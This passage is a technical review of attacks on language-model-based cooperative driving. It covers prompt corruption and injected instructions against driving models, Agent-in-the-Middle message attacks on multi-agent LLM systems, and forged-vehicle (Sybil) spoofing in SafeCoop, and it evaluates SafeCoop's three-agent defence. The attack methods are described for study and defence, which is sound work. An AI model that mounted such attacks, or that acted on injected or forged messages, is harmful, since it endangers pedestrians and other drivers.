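*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model that writes down its reasoning and outputs a path. Alpamayo 1 mostly ignored clearly written malicious instructions. With these instructions, the average error of its path on recorded scenes was between 0.84 and 0.88 metres, slightly lower than the 0.93 metres with a neutral prompt.

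Damaged text had a much larger effect. The researchers scrambled words, changed capital letters and altered individual characters, while keeping the meaning recognisable. In closed-loop simulation of 50 recorded scenes, they counted a run as affected if the car strayed further than it had with clean text for a sustained period. This happened in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with the newer Alpamayo 1.5. Many of these deviations were harmless. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added about three or four collisions.

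Malicious wording made little difference even in damaged text. On the recorded scenes, where the attacker could try up to 100 damaged versions of a prompt, the path changed substantially in 33.6% of cases with a neutral prompt and about 35% with a malicious one. Longer prompts were more vulnerable. The rate rose from 15.4% for a prompt of 12 tokens (the short units of text that a model processes) to 53.0% for one of 51 tokens. A message between cooperating cars is far longer, but nobody has shown that the trend continues.

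A simple program that corrects spelling and formatting before the model reads the prompt reduced the attacks' success rate at changing the model's reasoning as a whole from 83.6% to 42.8%. The program does nothing against false messages that are well written, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues do not claim that it does.

They also found only a weak connection between changes in the written reasoning and changes in the path. Sometimes one changed while the other stayed almost the same. To know whether a false message influenced a car, an engineer has to examine how it drove, because its written explanation may be misleading.

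*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports results that at first seem to conflict with these. Liao and colleagues inserted short malicious phrases into the prompts of several driving models and tested them on 5,689 recorded frames. Without an added defence, each model failed to produce a usable path for between 673 (12%) and 2,916 (51%) of the frames. They conclude that none of the models could defend itself effectively. Their method, which adapts the model using agreement between its sensors, reduced the failures from 2,916 to 32.

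These models mostly failed to answer, which is different from obeying. When they did produce a path, its average error hardly changed for most of them. The models in this study write the path as text, so a phrase that disrupts the answer's format can leave the car without a path. The car might then keep to its last plan or stop, depending on its fallback, and tests on recorded frames cannot show the result.

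In another test, Liao and colleagues added direct commands of the sort a driver might speak. They describe most models as robust to these commands, and the average path error changed little. Their own model's collision rate rose from 0.14% to 0.23%, but that increase corresponds to only about five of the 5,689 frames. Randomly deleting words from the prompt did far more damage, more than tripling the same model's path error.

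The two studies suggest that text can disrupt these models more easily than it can direct them. This is weak reassurance for cooperating cars. A model that makes little use of text is hard to command, but it would also gain little from honest messages, just as the untrained model in LANTERN gained little. SafeCoop's cars have to take account of what others write, and the spoofing result does not show how often they followed an inserted instruction.

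Research on language-model agents outside driving is more worrying. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (February 2025) introduced an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle, in which the attacker controls none of the agents and only intercepts and alters the messages between them. A language model writes the altered messages to suit the conversation and adjusts its approach as it goes. The attack could compromise the whole group's work. Agents in such groups normally act on one another's requests, which may make them easier to direct than a driving model with a stray order in its prompt. Cars that negotiate over who goes first would resemble those agents more than the single cars in the two driving studies do.

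## Posing as several vehicles

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as several vehicles that all report the same hazard. A car may accept these matching reports even if it would treat a single report as unreliable. But when Gao and colleagues added forged vehicles to content spoofing, the attacked cars' driving score went up.

### Why agreement is a poor check

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analysed the problem for peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers cooperate without a central operator. Some of the computers may be faulty or hostile, so these networks often use redundancy, for instance by giving the same task to several computers. This protects the network only if the computers are separate, because a single hostile computer with enough identities can control a large share of the network.

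The same problem affects a car that weighs reports from its neighbours. Suppose the car puts the odds of a stopped vehicle beyond the next bend at 1 to 100. A neighbour that can see the place reports a stopped vehicle 90% of the time when there is one and, by mistake, 10% of the time when there is none. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so k reports multiply them by:

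9ᵏ

Three independent reports raise the odds to 729 to 100, a probability of about 88%. If one sender wrote all three, the second and third add no information, and the probability should be about 8%. SafeCoop's driving model doesn't make this calculation, but any rule for trusting a majority of senders depends on the senders being independent.

Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that all participants have about the same resources. Resource testing relies on this assumption. It asks each identity to prove that it has, for example, its own computing power, so an attacker with more power than the others can pass several times. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* counted about eleven approaches and found no general solution. V2X networks do have authorities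 that issue certificates, but one car may hold 20 valid certificates at once.

### Many senders, one author

If N real vehicles send messages and the attacker invents m more, the receiving car gets the enlarged set:

L̂ = {l₁, …, l_N} ∪ {l_N₊₁, …, l_N₊ₘ}

In an example from Gao and colleagues, the attacker sends a five-second-old message under several false identities, each with a different position and speed. These false vehicles look like a sudden traffic jam ahead, so the receiving car may brake hard, forcing the cars behind it to brake too. In another example, the false vehicles all report the same invented obstacle from different viewpoints.

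Inventing an obstacle takes more work than faking a traffic jam. For a jam, the attacker can reuse one text and change only the metadata, because every new position adds another car to the queue. An invented obstacle has to be in the same place in every report. Suppose the false vehicles claim to be 20, 35 and 50 metres ahead of the receiving car, facing the same way, and the attacker wants the obstacle to appear 60 metres ahead of that car. The false vehicles then have to report it 40, 25 and 10 metres ahead of themselves. If all three sent the same sentence about an obstacle 10 metres ahead, the translation step would produce three obstacles, at 30, 45 and 60 metres.

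### What forged vehicles did to the driving score

Gao and colleagues combined forgery with content spoofing and varied the number of forged vehicles. The middle column is based on the assumption that the receiving car also receives messages from all three of its real partners.

| Forged vehicles | Share of incoming messages from forged vehicles | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30.31 |
| 3 | 50% | 35.13 |
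| 10 | 77% | 37.78 |
| 20 | 87% | 35.51 |

All three scores with forged vehicles were higher than the score without them. Gao and colleagues say the score tends to rise with the number of forged vehicles, but it fell between 10 and 20. Their full results for three forged vehicles also show that the cars did not simply become safer.

| Measure | Content spoofing alone | With three forged vehicles |
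|---|---|---|
| Route completion | 42.63% | 49.32% |
| Collisions with pedestrians per km | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Collisions with fixed objects per km | 0.41 | 0.10 |

Dividing the driving score by route completion gives an average infraction score of 0.71 in both columns, so the whole gain in the driving score came from cars getting further along their routes. They hit fixed objects much less often, but hit pedestrians 20% and other vehicles 31% more often per kilometre. Under the assumptions used earlier for content spoofing, estimated collisions with pedestrians and vehicles rose from 0.43 to 0.62 per kilometre of *planned* route. Forgery weakened the attack as measured by the driving score, but someone mainly concerned about injuries could conclude from the same results that it made the attack more dangerous.

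### The extra-computation explanation

Gao and colleagues suggest that the forged messages helped because they gave the model more text to process. In each layer, a language model computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token of its input, and later tokens can draw on the vectors of earlier ones. A prompt of K tokens gives the model K vectors per layer before it produces its first word of output. M extra tokens add M more vectors per layer, which the model could in principle use for intermediate results, even if the extra text means nothing.

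To test the idea, the researchers gave cars without partners a string of meaningless characters, such as repeated dots, in place of messages.

| Meaningless characters | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34.72 |
| 1,024 | 35.24 |
| 4,096 | 40.02 |

The control removes false content, honest content and contradictions between messages, yet the score still rose by 5.3 points with the longest string. If that effect is real, the extra text could also account for up to a quarter of the 21-point gain from sending honest messages over sending none.

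The size of the effect does not closely track the amount of text. If SafeCoop's messages are as long as those in the LangCoop tests, three forged vehicles add roughly 5,400 characters and 20 add about 36,000. That is almost seven times as much text, but the gain rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 points. The two experiments are hard to compare directly, because the effect might level off and because a run of dots makes fewer tokens than ordinary text of the same length.

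The collision rates fit the explanation less well. With three forged vehicles, the model hit pedestrians and other vehicles more often, though better decisions from extra computation should have made collisions less frequent.

### What the cited studies required

Gao and colleagues cite two studies of meaningless tokens in support. In both, the models needed special training before the tokens helped clearly.

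Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a very small, 34-million-parameter model from scratch on artificial problems. In the main one, the model received a list of short digit sequences and had to decide whether any three added up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. With 12 sequences, a model that had to answer immediately reached 66% accuracy, close to guessing. With a row of dots before the answer, it reached 100%.

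The model learned to use the dots only because half of its training examples showed a written solution that broke the problem into independent sums. When the researchers trained it on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. The model also failed to learn to use the dots from written solutions in which each step depended on an earlier result. Pfau and colleagues noted that two commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from such filler on standard tests, and concluded that the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit.

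Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, tested a special pause token on ordinary language tasks. They trained models with up to one billion parameters, inserting pauses at 10% of the positions in the training text, and then trained them further on each task, again with pauses. The larger model improved on eight of nine tasks. On a reading test, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 36.4% to 55.9%.

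When Goyal and colleagues added pauses only in the later, task-specific training, the gains were fewer and smaller, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 7.5% to between 6.5% and 6.9%. They also added 10 or 50 full stops to the input of a model that had never trained with pauses. This test, their closest to SafeCoop's control, brought no gain.

Gao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Barez and others, in which a model trained on random or corrupted reasoning did about as well as one trained on correct solutions. That benefit also came after training. SafeCoop's cars used GPT-4.1-mini without further training, so none of the three studies gives a good reason to expect the model to drive better with padded input.

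### Newer models that use filler without training

Later research makes the explanation more plausible. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* (2025), the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics problems that it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Adding a meaningless count from 1 upwards before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. Redwood Research's follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, reported that filler greatly helped the most capable models on questions that combine several remembered facts.

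Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, also found that off-the-shelf models can compute with meaningless filler text, using models whose internal states researchers can inspect. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. To check that the model was calculating at the filler positions, they copied its internal state at those positions from one problem to another. In a simpler task, with 100 dots, the model then gave the answer to the problem the state came from 13% of the time.

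These results still differ from SafeCoop's tests in ways that matter:

- The gains depend on the model. Qwen 3, a very large model, improved only slightly on one of Brauer and colleagues' tasks and not at all on addition. None of these studies reports a result for the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini.
- The position of the filler matters. Brauer and colleagues found a benefit only when it came between the question and the answer. Gao and colleagues do not say where in the prompt they put the meaningless characters.
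- The models in the filler studies had to answer without written reasoning. SafeCoop's cars first write a description of the scene and their intention. Writing already gives a model extra computation, and of a more useful kind, because each word can build on the ones before it. Filler may add little to that.
- Forged messages are not neutral filler. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, counting or the alphabet in scrambled order helped less than the same sequence in its normal order. A message about an invented emergency could distract a model much more than a scrambled count.

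Extra text does not reliably improve driving. In CoopReflect, which used a different system, untrained cars left a motorway successfully less often when they received messages and so had more text to read. For SafeCoop's cars, the computation explanation remains a guess supported by one small experiment.

### Other explanations

Chance could account for all of these increases. By the earlier estimate, the difference between two average scores has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The forged vehicles raised the score by 4.8, 7.5 and 5.2 points, and the meaningless characters raised it by at most 5.3. All three increases from forged vehicles are measured against the same result for content spoofing alone, so they are weaker evidence than three independent comparisons would be. If that result was unusually low, every version with forged vehicles would appear to raise the score. Even if forgery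 had no effect, the score without it would be the lowest of the four a quarter of the time.

The forged messages may also have contradicted one another. Since the attack picks inserted instructions at random, one forged vehicle might report a swerving motorcycle while another gives permission to speed up. Gao and colleagues do not say whether the forged messages agreed. A model that receives many conflicting reports may ignore the messages and rely on its own camera. The scores fit this possibility well, since all three are between 0.4 and 3.1 points above the 34.72 that cars scored without messages.

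A third possibility is that additional messages dilute the false instruction. It makes up a large part of what the model reads from other cars when it appears in one of three messages, but is easier to overlook in one of 23. This works only if the additional messages are less harmful than the original. Gao and colleagues describe the injected information as "partially harmful or misleading", which is consistent with this, but the added text would also make honest warnings easier to overlook.

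### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by controlling what the extra text contains. Each row of the table describes a change, and the other columns show whether it should raise the driving score. The added text should have the same number of tokens in every row.

| Change | Extra computation | Contradiction | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no messages to meaningless text only | Rises | Does not rise | Does not rise |
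| From one false message to the same message plus meaningless text | Rises | Does not rise | Rises |
| From one false message to ten vehicles that agree on the same false hazard | Rises | Does not rise | Does not rise |
| From one false message to ten vehicles that report different false hazards | Rises | Rises | Does not rise |

More than one of the explanations could be right, which would make the pattern less clear. If the results were due to chance, none of the changes would produce a consistent rise over repeated runs. With a standard deviation of 30 points per route, as assumed earlier, a study would need about 560 independent results per condition, or about 18 runs of all 32 scenarios, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the same scenarios across conditions could reduce the number of runs needed.

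The change to ten agreeing vehicles is also the only one that tests the danger Douceur described. If agreement makes a driving model more likely to act on a false report, the score should fall with this change. SafeCoop's published results cannot confirm or rule this out, because they do not show that the forged vehicles agreed. A fair test would give each forged vehicle a text that fits its claimed position, so that all ten place the hazard at the same spot on the road, outside the view of the receiving car's camera.

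## Whether more access does more harm

In SafeCoop's results, harm does not rise steadily with the attacker's access. The table lists the attacks in Gao and colleagues' order, from the simplest level of access to the most complex. The receiving cars have no defence. Honest messages raise the driving score from 34.72 to 55.94, and the third column gives the share of that 21.22-point gain that each attack removes.

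| Condition | Driving score | Share of benefit lost | Route completion | Score divided by completion | Pedestrian collisions per km | Vehicle collisions per km | Fixed-object collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 55.94 | 0% | 72.07% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Connection disruption | 39.60 | 77% | 58.02% | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Relay and replay | 42.30 | 64% | 58.08% | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
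| Content spoofing | 30.31 | 121% | 42.63% | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Content spoofing with three forged vehicles | 35.13 | 98% | 49.32% | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| No messages | 34.72 | 100% | 55.71% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.75 |

Content spoofing on its own is the only attack that made cars score lower than cars that never communicate. With three forged vehicles added, the cars scored almost the same as those that never communicate.

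The two attacks that falsify content lowered the score more than either attack that only blocks or delays messages. But relay and replay did less damage than blocking, though they need more control over the channel, and content spoofing did less damage when forged vehicles were added. The attack with more access did more harm in four of the six possible pairs. A random ordering of the attacks would match at least four pairs 9 times in 24, so the scores are weak evidence that more access does more harm.

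### Crashed cars and stuck cars

Collisions, however, become less frequent as the attacker's access increases. The three collision rates add up to 2.85 per kilometre under connection disruption, 1.70 under relay and replay, 1.41 under content spoofing and 1.36 with forged vehicles, although the last two figures are practically equal. Connection disruption is also the only attack under which cars hit pedestrians and other vehicles more often than cars without messages did.

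The gap widens when collisions are counted per kilometre of planned route, which includes the distance that cars failed to cover. Under the assumptions used earlier for content spoofing, connection disruption caused about 1.65 collisions per planned kilometre, relay and replay 0.99, and content spoofing 0.60. A road authority trying to prevent injuries would therefore rank connection disruption as the worst of these attacks. A fleet operator whose cars keep getting stuck in traffic would worry more about content spoofing, which caused the lowest route completion.

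Dividing the driving score by route completion gives a rough penalty factor for infractions. Connection disruption again has the worst result of the attacks, at 0.68, but the others are all at or below 0.73. That range is too narrow to rank the attacks, because a ratio of two averages can differ a lot from the average infraction score. For example, if one car finishes its route with an infraction score of 0.5 and another stops after 10% of its route without an infraction, their average infraction score is 0.75, but the ratio is 0.55.

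A system can also get a high driving score while making the wrong decisions. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested driving systems in CARLA on families of similar scenes, including some where the right decision was to stop. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score (71.8) but the lowest decision accuracy (0.26 out of 1). TF++ had the lowest driving score (59.5), even though in one series of tests it stopped every time the gap ahead was too narrow. These systems drove alone and no one attacked them, but the score has the same weakness when it is used to compare attacks.

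An attack can also replace one kind of failure with another. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues damaged the text in a single car's prompt, the effect on safety depended on the model and the type of incident. A car that was already driving unstably sometimes avoided one failure because the attack pushed it off its path, but then had a different one.

### What more access can add in principle

An attacker with more options can always ignore the extra ones. Let A and B be the sets of changes that two attackers can make to the messages, and suppose that B contains everything in A. With M as the measure of how well the victim drives, the lowest value that each attacker can reach satisfies:

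min M over B ≤ min M over A

An attacker who can forge vehicles can also choose to forge none. If spoofing alone lowers the driving score to 30.31, an attacker who can also forge vehicles can lower it at least as far. The score of 35.13 with forged vehicles therefore reflects either chance or poor use of the forged vehicles. Similarly, a relay attacker could block messages whenever that did more harm than delaying them.

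This reasoning applies only if one attacker has all the powers of the other, which is not true of a jammer and a lying insider. Only experiments can show which of those two does more harm, and in SafeCoop's, one lowered the driving score more while the other caused more collisions.

How an attacker uses its access can matter more than how much it has. Changing a hazard's reported position takes more access than delaying a message, but in the LANTERN tests by Liu and colleagues, a random error of 2 metres in the position removed none of the warning's benefit, while starting the warning late removed 50%. Continuing the warning for too long removed 30%. An attacker would not choose the position error at random, however, and a deliberate error might do more harm.

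### The same question for structured messages

In their simulation of numerical V2X messages, Gaber and colleagues tested nine groups of attacks, including replay and flooding, with 76 attack profiles in all. They ran each group separately in the same simulated traffic, and added one run with all nine groups combined and one with no attack. Message security was off, and only 150 of the 1,870 vehicles could react to messages.

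| Attack group | Profiles | Vehicles that acted on attacked messages | Collisions | Collisions involving a vehicle that was acting on one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| False position or sudden disappearance | 5 | 11 | 74 | 1 |
| False speed | 7 | 46 | 105 | 17 |
| False acceleration | 6 | 52 | 62 | 3 |
| False heading or turning rate | 19 | 34 | 75 | 0 |
| False vehicle size | 18 | 49 | 66 | 0 |
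| Replayed or outdated data | 3 | 58 | 61 | 0 |
| Flooding | 3 | 69 | 65 | 0 |
| False identities and invented vehicles | 7 | 48 | 76 | 7 |
| Attacks on particular safety applications | 8 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| All groups together | 76 | 42 | 66 | 7 |

Only the increase in collisions with false speed, from 66 to 105, clearly stands out. If collisions were independent, this difference would have a standard error of about 13, so the increase of 39 would be three standard errors. The next largest increase, 10 collisions with false identities, is less than one standard error. Collisions are not fully independent, because one crash can block the road and cause another, so even the result for false speed needs repeating with other traffic.

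Posing as several vehicles did no clear extra damage here either, causing about as many collisions as sending false headings (75) or false positions (74) under a single identity. Reaching more cars also did not lead to more collisions. Flooding influenced 69 vehicles, the most of any group, but left the collision total practically unchanged.

All the attackers in this simulation send from their own radios, and the groups differ in what they send and how often. The experiment therefore cannot show whether controlling the channel is more dangerous than belonging to the network. But attacks at the same level of access can differ greatly in the harm they do, and a single score for each level hides this. In the simulation, false speed added 39 collisions and false vehicle size added none, although both would count as content spoofing in SafeCoop.

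In one collision, a stationary car falsely reported a speed of 46.19 metres per second (about 166 km/h). The car behind, which was barely moving, set itself a target speed of 18 metres per second in response. It accelerated and hit the stationary car about two seconds later at 6.57 metres per second (24 km/h). The simulator normally limits each vehicle to a speed at which it can safely follow the one ahead, but Gaber and colleagues disabled this check while a vehicle was acting on a message. A car that also used its own sensors would probably have noticed the stationary vehicle ahead, so these totals may exaggerate the danger of each false message.

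Collision totals can also miss harm. When all nine groups attacked together, the total stayed at 66, but near misses rose from 794 to 859. A near miss here is an encounter in which two vehicles would have collided within 1.5 seconds if they had kept moving as they were. False vehicle size had a similar effect, with 861 near misses. SafeCoop's published measures do not include near misses.

### When a deceived car tells the truth

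In the false-speed run, 88 of the 105 collisions involved no vehicle that was acting on an attacked message at that moment. Those 88 are 22 more than the total number of collisions without an attack. Some of the excess may be chance, but an attack can also affect cars that never act on a false message.

Gaber and colleagues traced one such sequence in the run that combined all the attacks. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and an honest car, A, started to move in response. In its next message, A correctly reported that it was moving. Another honest car, B, received that message less than a second after the attacker's report and responded by accelerating from rest too. Because A's message was true and came from an honest sender, it would pass a signature check and a comparison with B's own sensor readings.

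The same could happen between cars that exchange sentences. In SafeCoop's decision cycle, each car writes its text from its own observations, so a car misled by a false claim would not repeat it. But if the car brakes for an invented hazard, its metadata will correctly report the lower speed, and the cars behind will see it slow down. In a system where cars also base their text on messages they have received, the false claim could spread through messages from cars the attacker does not control. SafeCoop's driving score averages over all the cars, so it includes any indirect harm but cannot separate it from the harm to the car that received the false message.

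### Chance and attack strength

Gao and colleagues report each result as a single number with no estimate of its uncertainty. If scores vary between routes as much as assumed earlier, the difference between two average scores has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The four attacks lowered the score by 1.8 to 3.4 standard errors, but the largest difference between attacks, the 12 points separating content spoofing from relay and replay, is only 1.6 standard errors. The evidence that attacks do harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that one attack does more harm than another. The shares of benefit lost are even less certain, with standard errors of roughly 30 to 40 percentage points, because chance affects both baselines as well as the attacked score.

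Repeating a run solves this problem only if researchers also report the spread. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022) found that CARLA could not run fully deterministically, so repeated evaluations never gave exactly the same result. *Beyond Infraction Scores* treats each run as a random draw, uses several random seeds, and repeatedly resamples the runs to estimate how much a result could vary. SafeCoop's scores lack uncertainty intervals, which the same method would provide.

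The attacks may also have differed in strength, since the loss rate and the length of the delays are unknown. In *SwarmDrive* (2026), a study of cars that share semantic information at a junction with a blocked view, the success rate fell gradually as more packets were lost. A car on its own succeeded 69.8% of the time. That figure comes from a separate test with a harsher radio model, which should not affect a car that doesn't rely on messages.

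| Packets lost | Success rate | Share of cooperation's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 18% |
| 20% | 85.9% | 37% |
| 40% | 76.9% | 72% |

Blocking could therefore rank well below SafeCoop's relay and replay attacks (64%) or slightly above them, depending on the loss rate. Researchers could measure each attack at several strengths and compare the curves, with the same number of cars under attack each time. They cannot set all attacks to the same strength, because a 20% loss rate has no natural equivalent in seconds of delay or metres of false position.

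### Other driving models

Gao and colleagues compared several models for detecting attacks, but the cars they attacked all ran on GPT-4.1-mini. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a newer driving model.

How much benefit an attack can remove depends heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues tested five versions of models built for driving on the LangCoop test bed, with two cars and no attacker. Exchanging language raised one car's driving score by 1 to 7 points, compared with 21 in SafeCoop. When the benefit is this small, the share of it that an attack removes is no longer a useful measure. An attack that lowered a car's score by 5 points would remove 500% of a 1-point gain, although every attack in SafeCoop lowered scores by more than 5 points.

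Newer systems may also drive much better before any attack. *CoLMIN* (2026), in which cars negotiate their paths using language models, reports an overall driving score of 90.12 in its own interactive scenarios, again without an attacker. The scenarios differ too much to compare that score directly with SafeCoop's 55.94. But a false message can worsen driving more when cars rarely crash to begin with, and cars that rely on negotiation to avoid conflicts could be especially vulnerable to another car that breaks an agreement. A stronger model might, however, be better at detecting messages that contradict its camera images. Without attack tests on such systems, it is unknown whether blocking messages would still cause the most collisions and false content the most unfinished routes.

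## What the receiving car can detect

A receiving car has to infer an attack from the messages that arrive or fail to arrive, and the signs it could notice depend on the attack.

| Attack | What the receiver could notice | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Connection disruption | A gap where a message should be | The sender may simply have driven out of range |
| Relay | An old time stamp, or a description that no longer matches the camera image | The message has no time stamp and little has moved |
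| Replay | Two messages from one sender that disagree | The old and new messages are nearly the same |
| Content spoofing | A conflict with the camera, with other senders or with the sender's earlier messages, or an instruction to drive dangerously | Only the sender could have seen the supposed hazard |
| Multi-connection forgery | Senders at positions where the camera shows no vehicle | Other traffic hides those positions |

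A car can easily notice gaps in the messages it receives but learns little about their cause, since a large lorry can also block a radio signal. A false report about a visible stretch of road gives the car better evidence if it compares the report with its camera image. The basic decision cycle of SafeCoop's cars doesn't include this comparison, so Gao and colleagues added a defence that examines each sender's messages before the driving model uses them.

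### SafeCoop's three checks

The defence consists of three language-model agents that run in parallel. All of them can use the car's sensor data and a buffer of recent messages from each sender.

The firewall agent checks what the text means. It first picks out the fields of a message that could contain harmful information, such as a false obstacle report, or malicious intent, such as a command to make a dangerous manoeuvre. It then scores each of those fields from 1 to 5 and uses the highest score as its result, so harmless fields cannot lower the result when another field is dangerous.

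SafeCoop's language-perception consistency agent compares the message with the image from the receiving car's front camera. A translation function first converts the sender's description to the receiver's viewpoint, and the agent then looks for missing objects, invented objects and wrong descriptions. It checks only the area visible to both cars. A false report about a vehicle approaching from behind would escape this check, because the front camera does not show the area behind the car.

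The multi-source consensus agent looks for senders that disagree with the majority, compares each message with the ego vehicle's own message, and compares it with the same sender's previous report. Each check produces a score, and the agent's result is the average of the three.

### From scores to a verdict

Let F be the firewall's score, C the score from the camera check and M the score from the consensus check. The overall score is their average:

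s = (F + C + M) / 3

Gao and colleagues call s a trust score, but a *high* value indicates suspicion. If s is above 2.5, the defence treats the sender as malicious or its channel as corrupted.

Suppose a neighbour reports a stopped lorry 30 metres ahead, while the front camera shows an empty road. The firewall gives the report a 3 and the camera check gives it a 5. Within the consensus check, disagreement with the other senders scores 4, disagreement with the car's own message scores 5, and the lorry's sudden appearance since the last message scores 3. The consensus scores average to M = (4 + 5 + 3)/3 = 4, and the three checks average to s = (3 + 5 + 4)/3 = 4, so the defence flags the sender.

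The table applies the same rule to three harder cases. The individual scores are again illustrative.

| Message | F | C | M | s | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented lorry on a visible road | 3 | 5 | (4 + 5 + 3)/3 = 4 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Invented pedestrian behind a parked van | 3 | 1 | (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 | 2.00 | No |
| Dangerous command, with no other sign of trouble | 5 | 1 | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 | 2.33 | No |
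| Old message that only the comparison over time detects | 1 | 1 | (1 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2.33 | 1.44 | No |

Gao and colleagues want a single high-risk field to be enough to flag a message. Averaging prevents this, because a 5 from the firewall and a 1 from each of the other checks add up to 7, and a flag requires more than 7.5. The comparison with earlier messages has even less influence, since it contributes only a ninth of the overall score. The published prompts for the camera check and for two of the consensus comparisons also ask for a yes or no, and the paper does not explain how that answer becomes a score from 1 to 5.

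### Driving with the defence

| Attack | Driving score, no defence | Driving score, with defence | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay and replay | 42.30 | 46.26 | 29% |
| Content spoofing | 30.31 | 51.27 | 82% |
| Content spoofing with three forged vehicles | 35.13 | 52.62 | 84% |

The last column compares the improvement with the drop from 55.94, the cars' score with honest messages. Given the standard error of about 7.5 points estimated earlier, the gains against content spoofing are probably real, but the 4-point gain against relay and replay could easily be noise.

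A car that ignored every message would score about 34.72. The defended cars scored much higher than that under content spoofing, so the defence must have let through much useful information while removing false text. With forged vehicles, the defended cars also completed 65.27% of their routes, compared with 49.32% for undefended cars, and their three collision rates added up to 1.06 per kilometre, compared with 1.36. They took 108 seconds on average, compared with 87 for cars with honest messages and no attacker. Gao and colleagues suggest that the defended cars drove more cautiously.

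The comparison does not include a condition in which cars run the defence and nobody attacks. That condition would show how much the defence harms driving when it classifies honest senders as untrustworthy, which would be its only effect on most journeys because most have no attacker.

### How often the defence finds the attacker

The SafeCoop paper measures detection by the F1 score, which counts both missed attackers and false alarms. Let TP be the number of malicious senders that the defence flags, FP the number of honest senders that it flags, and FN the number of malicious senders that it misses. Then:

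F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If one of three senders is malicious and the defence flags it along with one honest car, F1 is 2/3, or 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. Gao and colleagues calculate F1 at every time step and average the results.

| Attack | F1 |
|---|---|
| Connection disruption | 51.05 |
| Relay and replay | 33.43 |
| Content spoofing | 62.25 |
| Content spoofing with three forged vehicles | 67.32 |

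These scores are hard to compare across attacks because F1 depends on what share of senders are malicious. A defence that flagged every sender would score 50 if one in three were malicious, but 80 if four in six were. The higher score for forged vehicles therefore doesn't show that they are easier to detect.

The defence has its lowest F1 score, 33.43, against relay and replay attacks. Gao and colleagues also report the overlap between the flagged and the malicious senders, TP / (TP + FP + FN), which averages 31.01 for these attacks. For a single verdict, the overlap equals F1 if the verdict is completely right or identifies no attacker, and is lower than F1 otherwise. With at most three other cars, averages this close imply that the defence identified no attacker in about 60% of time steps, which helps to explain the low score.

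Yet the defence flagged almost every attacker at some point. The average time to first detection was 2.10 (seconds in the results table, but steps in the definition), even though an attacker that is never flagged counts as 500 steps. The defence therefore seems to have flagged attackers early and then stopped flagging them. A car could remember which senders it has flagged and keep excluding them, but each false alarm would then last longer too.

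The firewall detects nothing harmful in a delayed message, and camera images can conflict with the message only if something in view has moved. The third check, comparison with earlier messages, barely affects the verdict, as the scoring example showed. None of the three checks compares time stamps, which Gao and colleagues recommend. The defence's timer only limits how long each agent may take.

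When an attacker blocks messages, the defence can detect that something is wrong with the channel (the F1 of 51.05 measures this), but it works by removing messages and cannot recreate one that never arrived. For this reason, Gao and colleagues did not test driving with the defence under connection disruption. A car that notices a gap can still slow down or leave more room. Similarly, when an attacker rewrites an honest car's message, filtering removes the false text but cannot recover the original warning.

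### Which check did the work

Gao and colleagues also added the checks one at a time.

| Checks in use | Relay and replay: driving score | Relay and replay: F1 | Spoofing with forgery: driving score | Spoofing with forgery: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.30 | – | 35.13 | – |
| Firewall | 41.00 | 14.72 | 49.29 | 55.24 |
| Firewall and camera check | 45.19 | 28.61 | 51.78 | 62.13 |
| All three | 46.26 | 33.43 | 52.62 | 67.32 |

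Against spoofing with forgery, the firewall alone provided about four fifths of the improvement in driving. This attack was relatively easy for it to detect because some of the inserted lines openly give permission to break traffic rules, which is the kind of text the firewall checks for. A false but unremarkable report would be harder for it to detect.

The firewall alone was useless against relay and replay. Adding the camera check nearly doubled F1, presumably because an old description often no longer matches the view ahead. Adding the consensus check then shortened the average time to first detection from 7.50 to 2.10. Gao and colleagues always added the checks in the same order, so it is unknown how well the camera or consensus check would work alone.

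### The choice of model and the delay

In the results so far, the defence runs on GPT-4.1, a larger model than the GPT-4.1-mini that drives the cars. Gao and colleagues repeated the detection test with five other models, using content spoofing with forged vehicles as the attack.

| Model running the defence | F1 | Total delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.85 | 1.01 s | 14 m |
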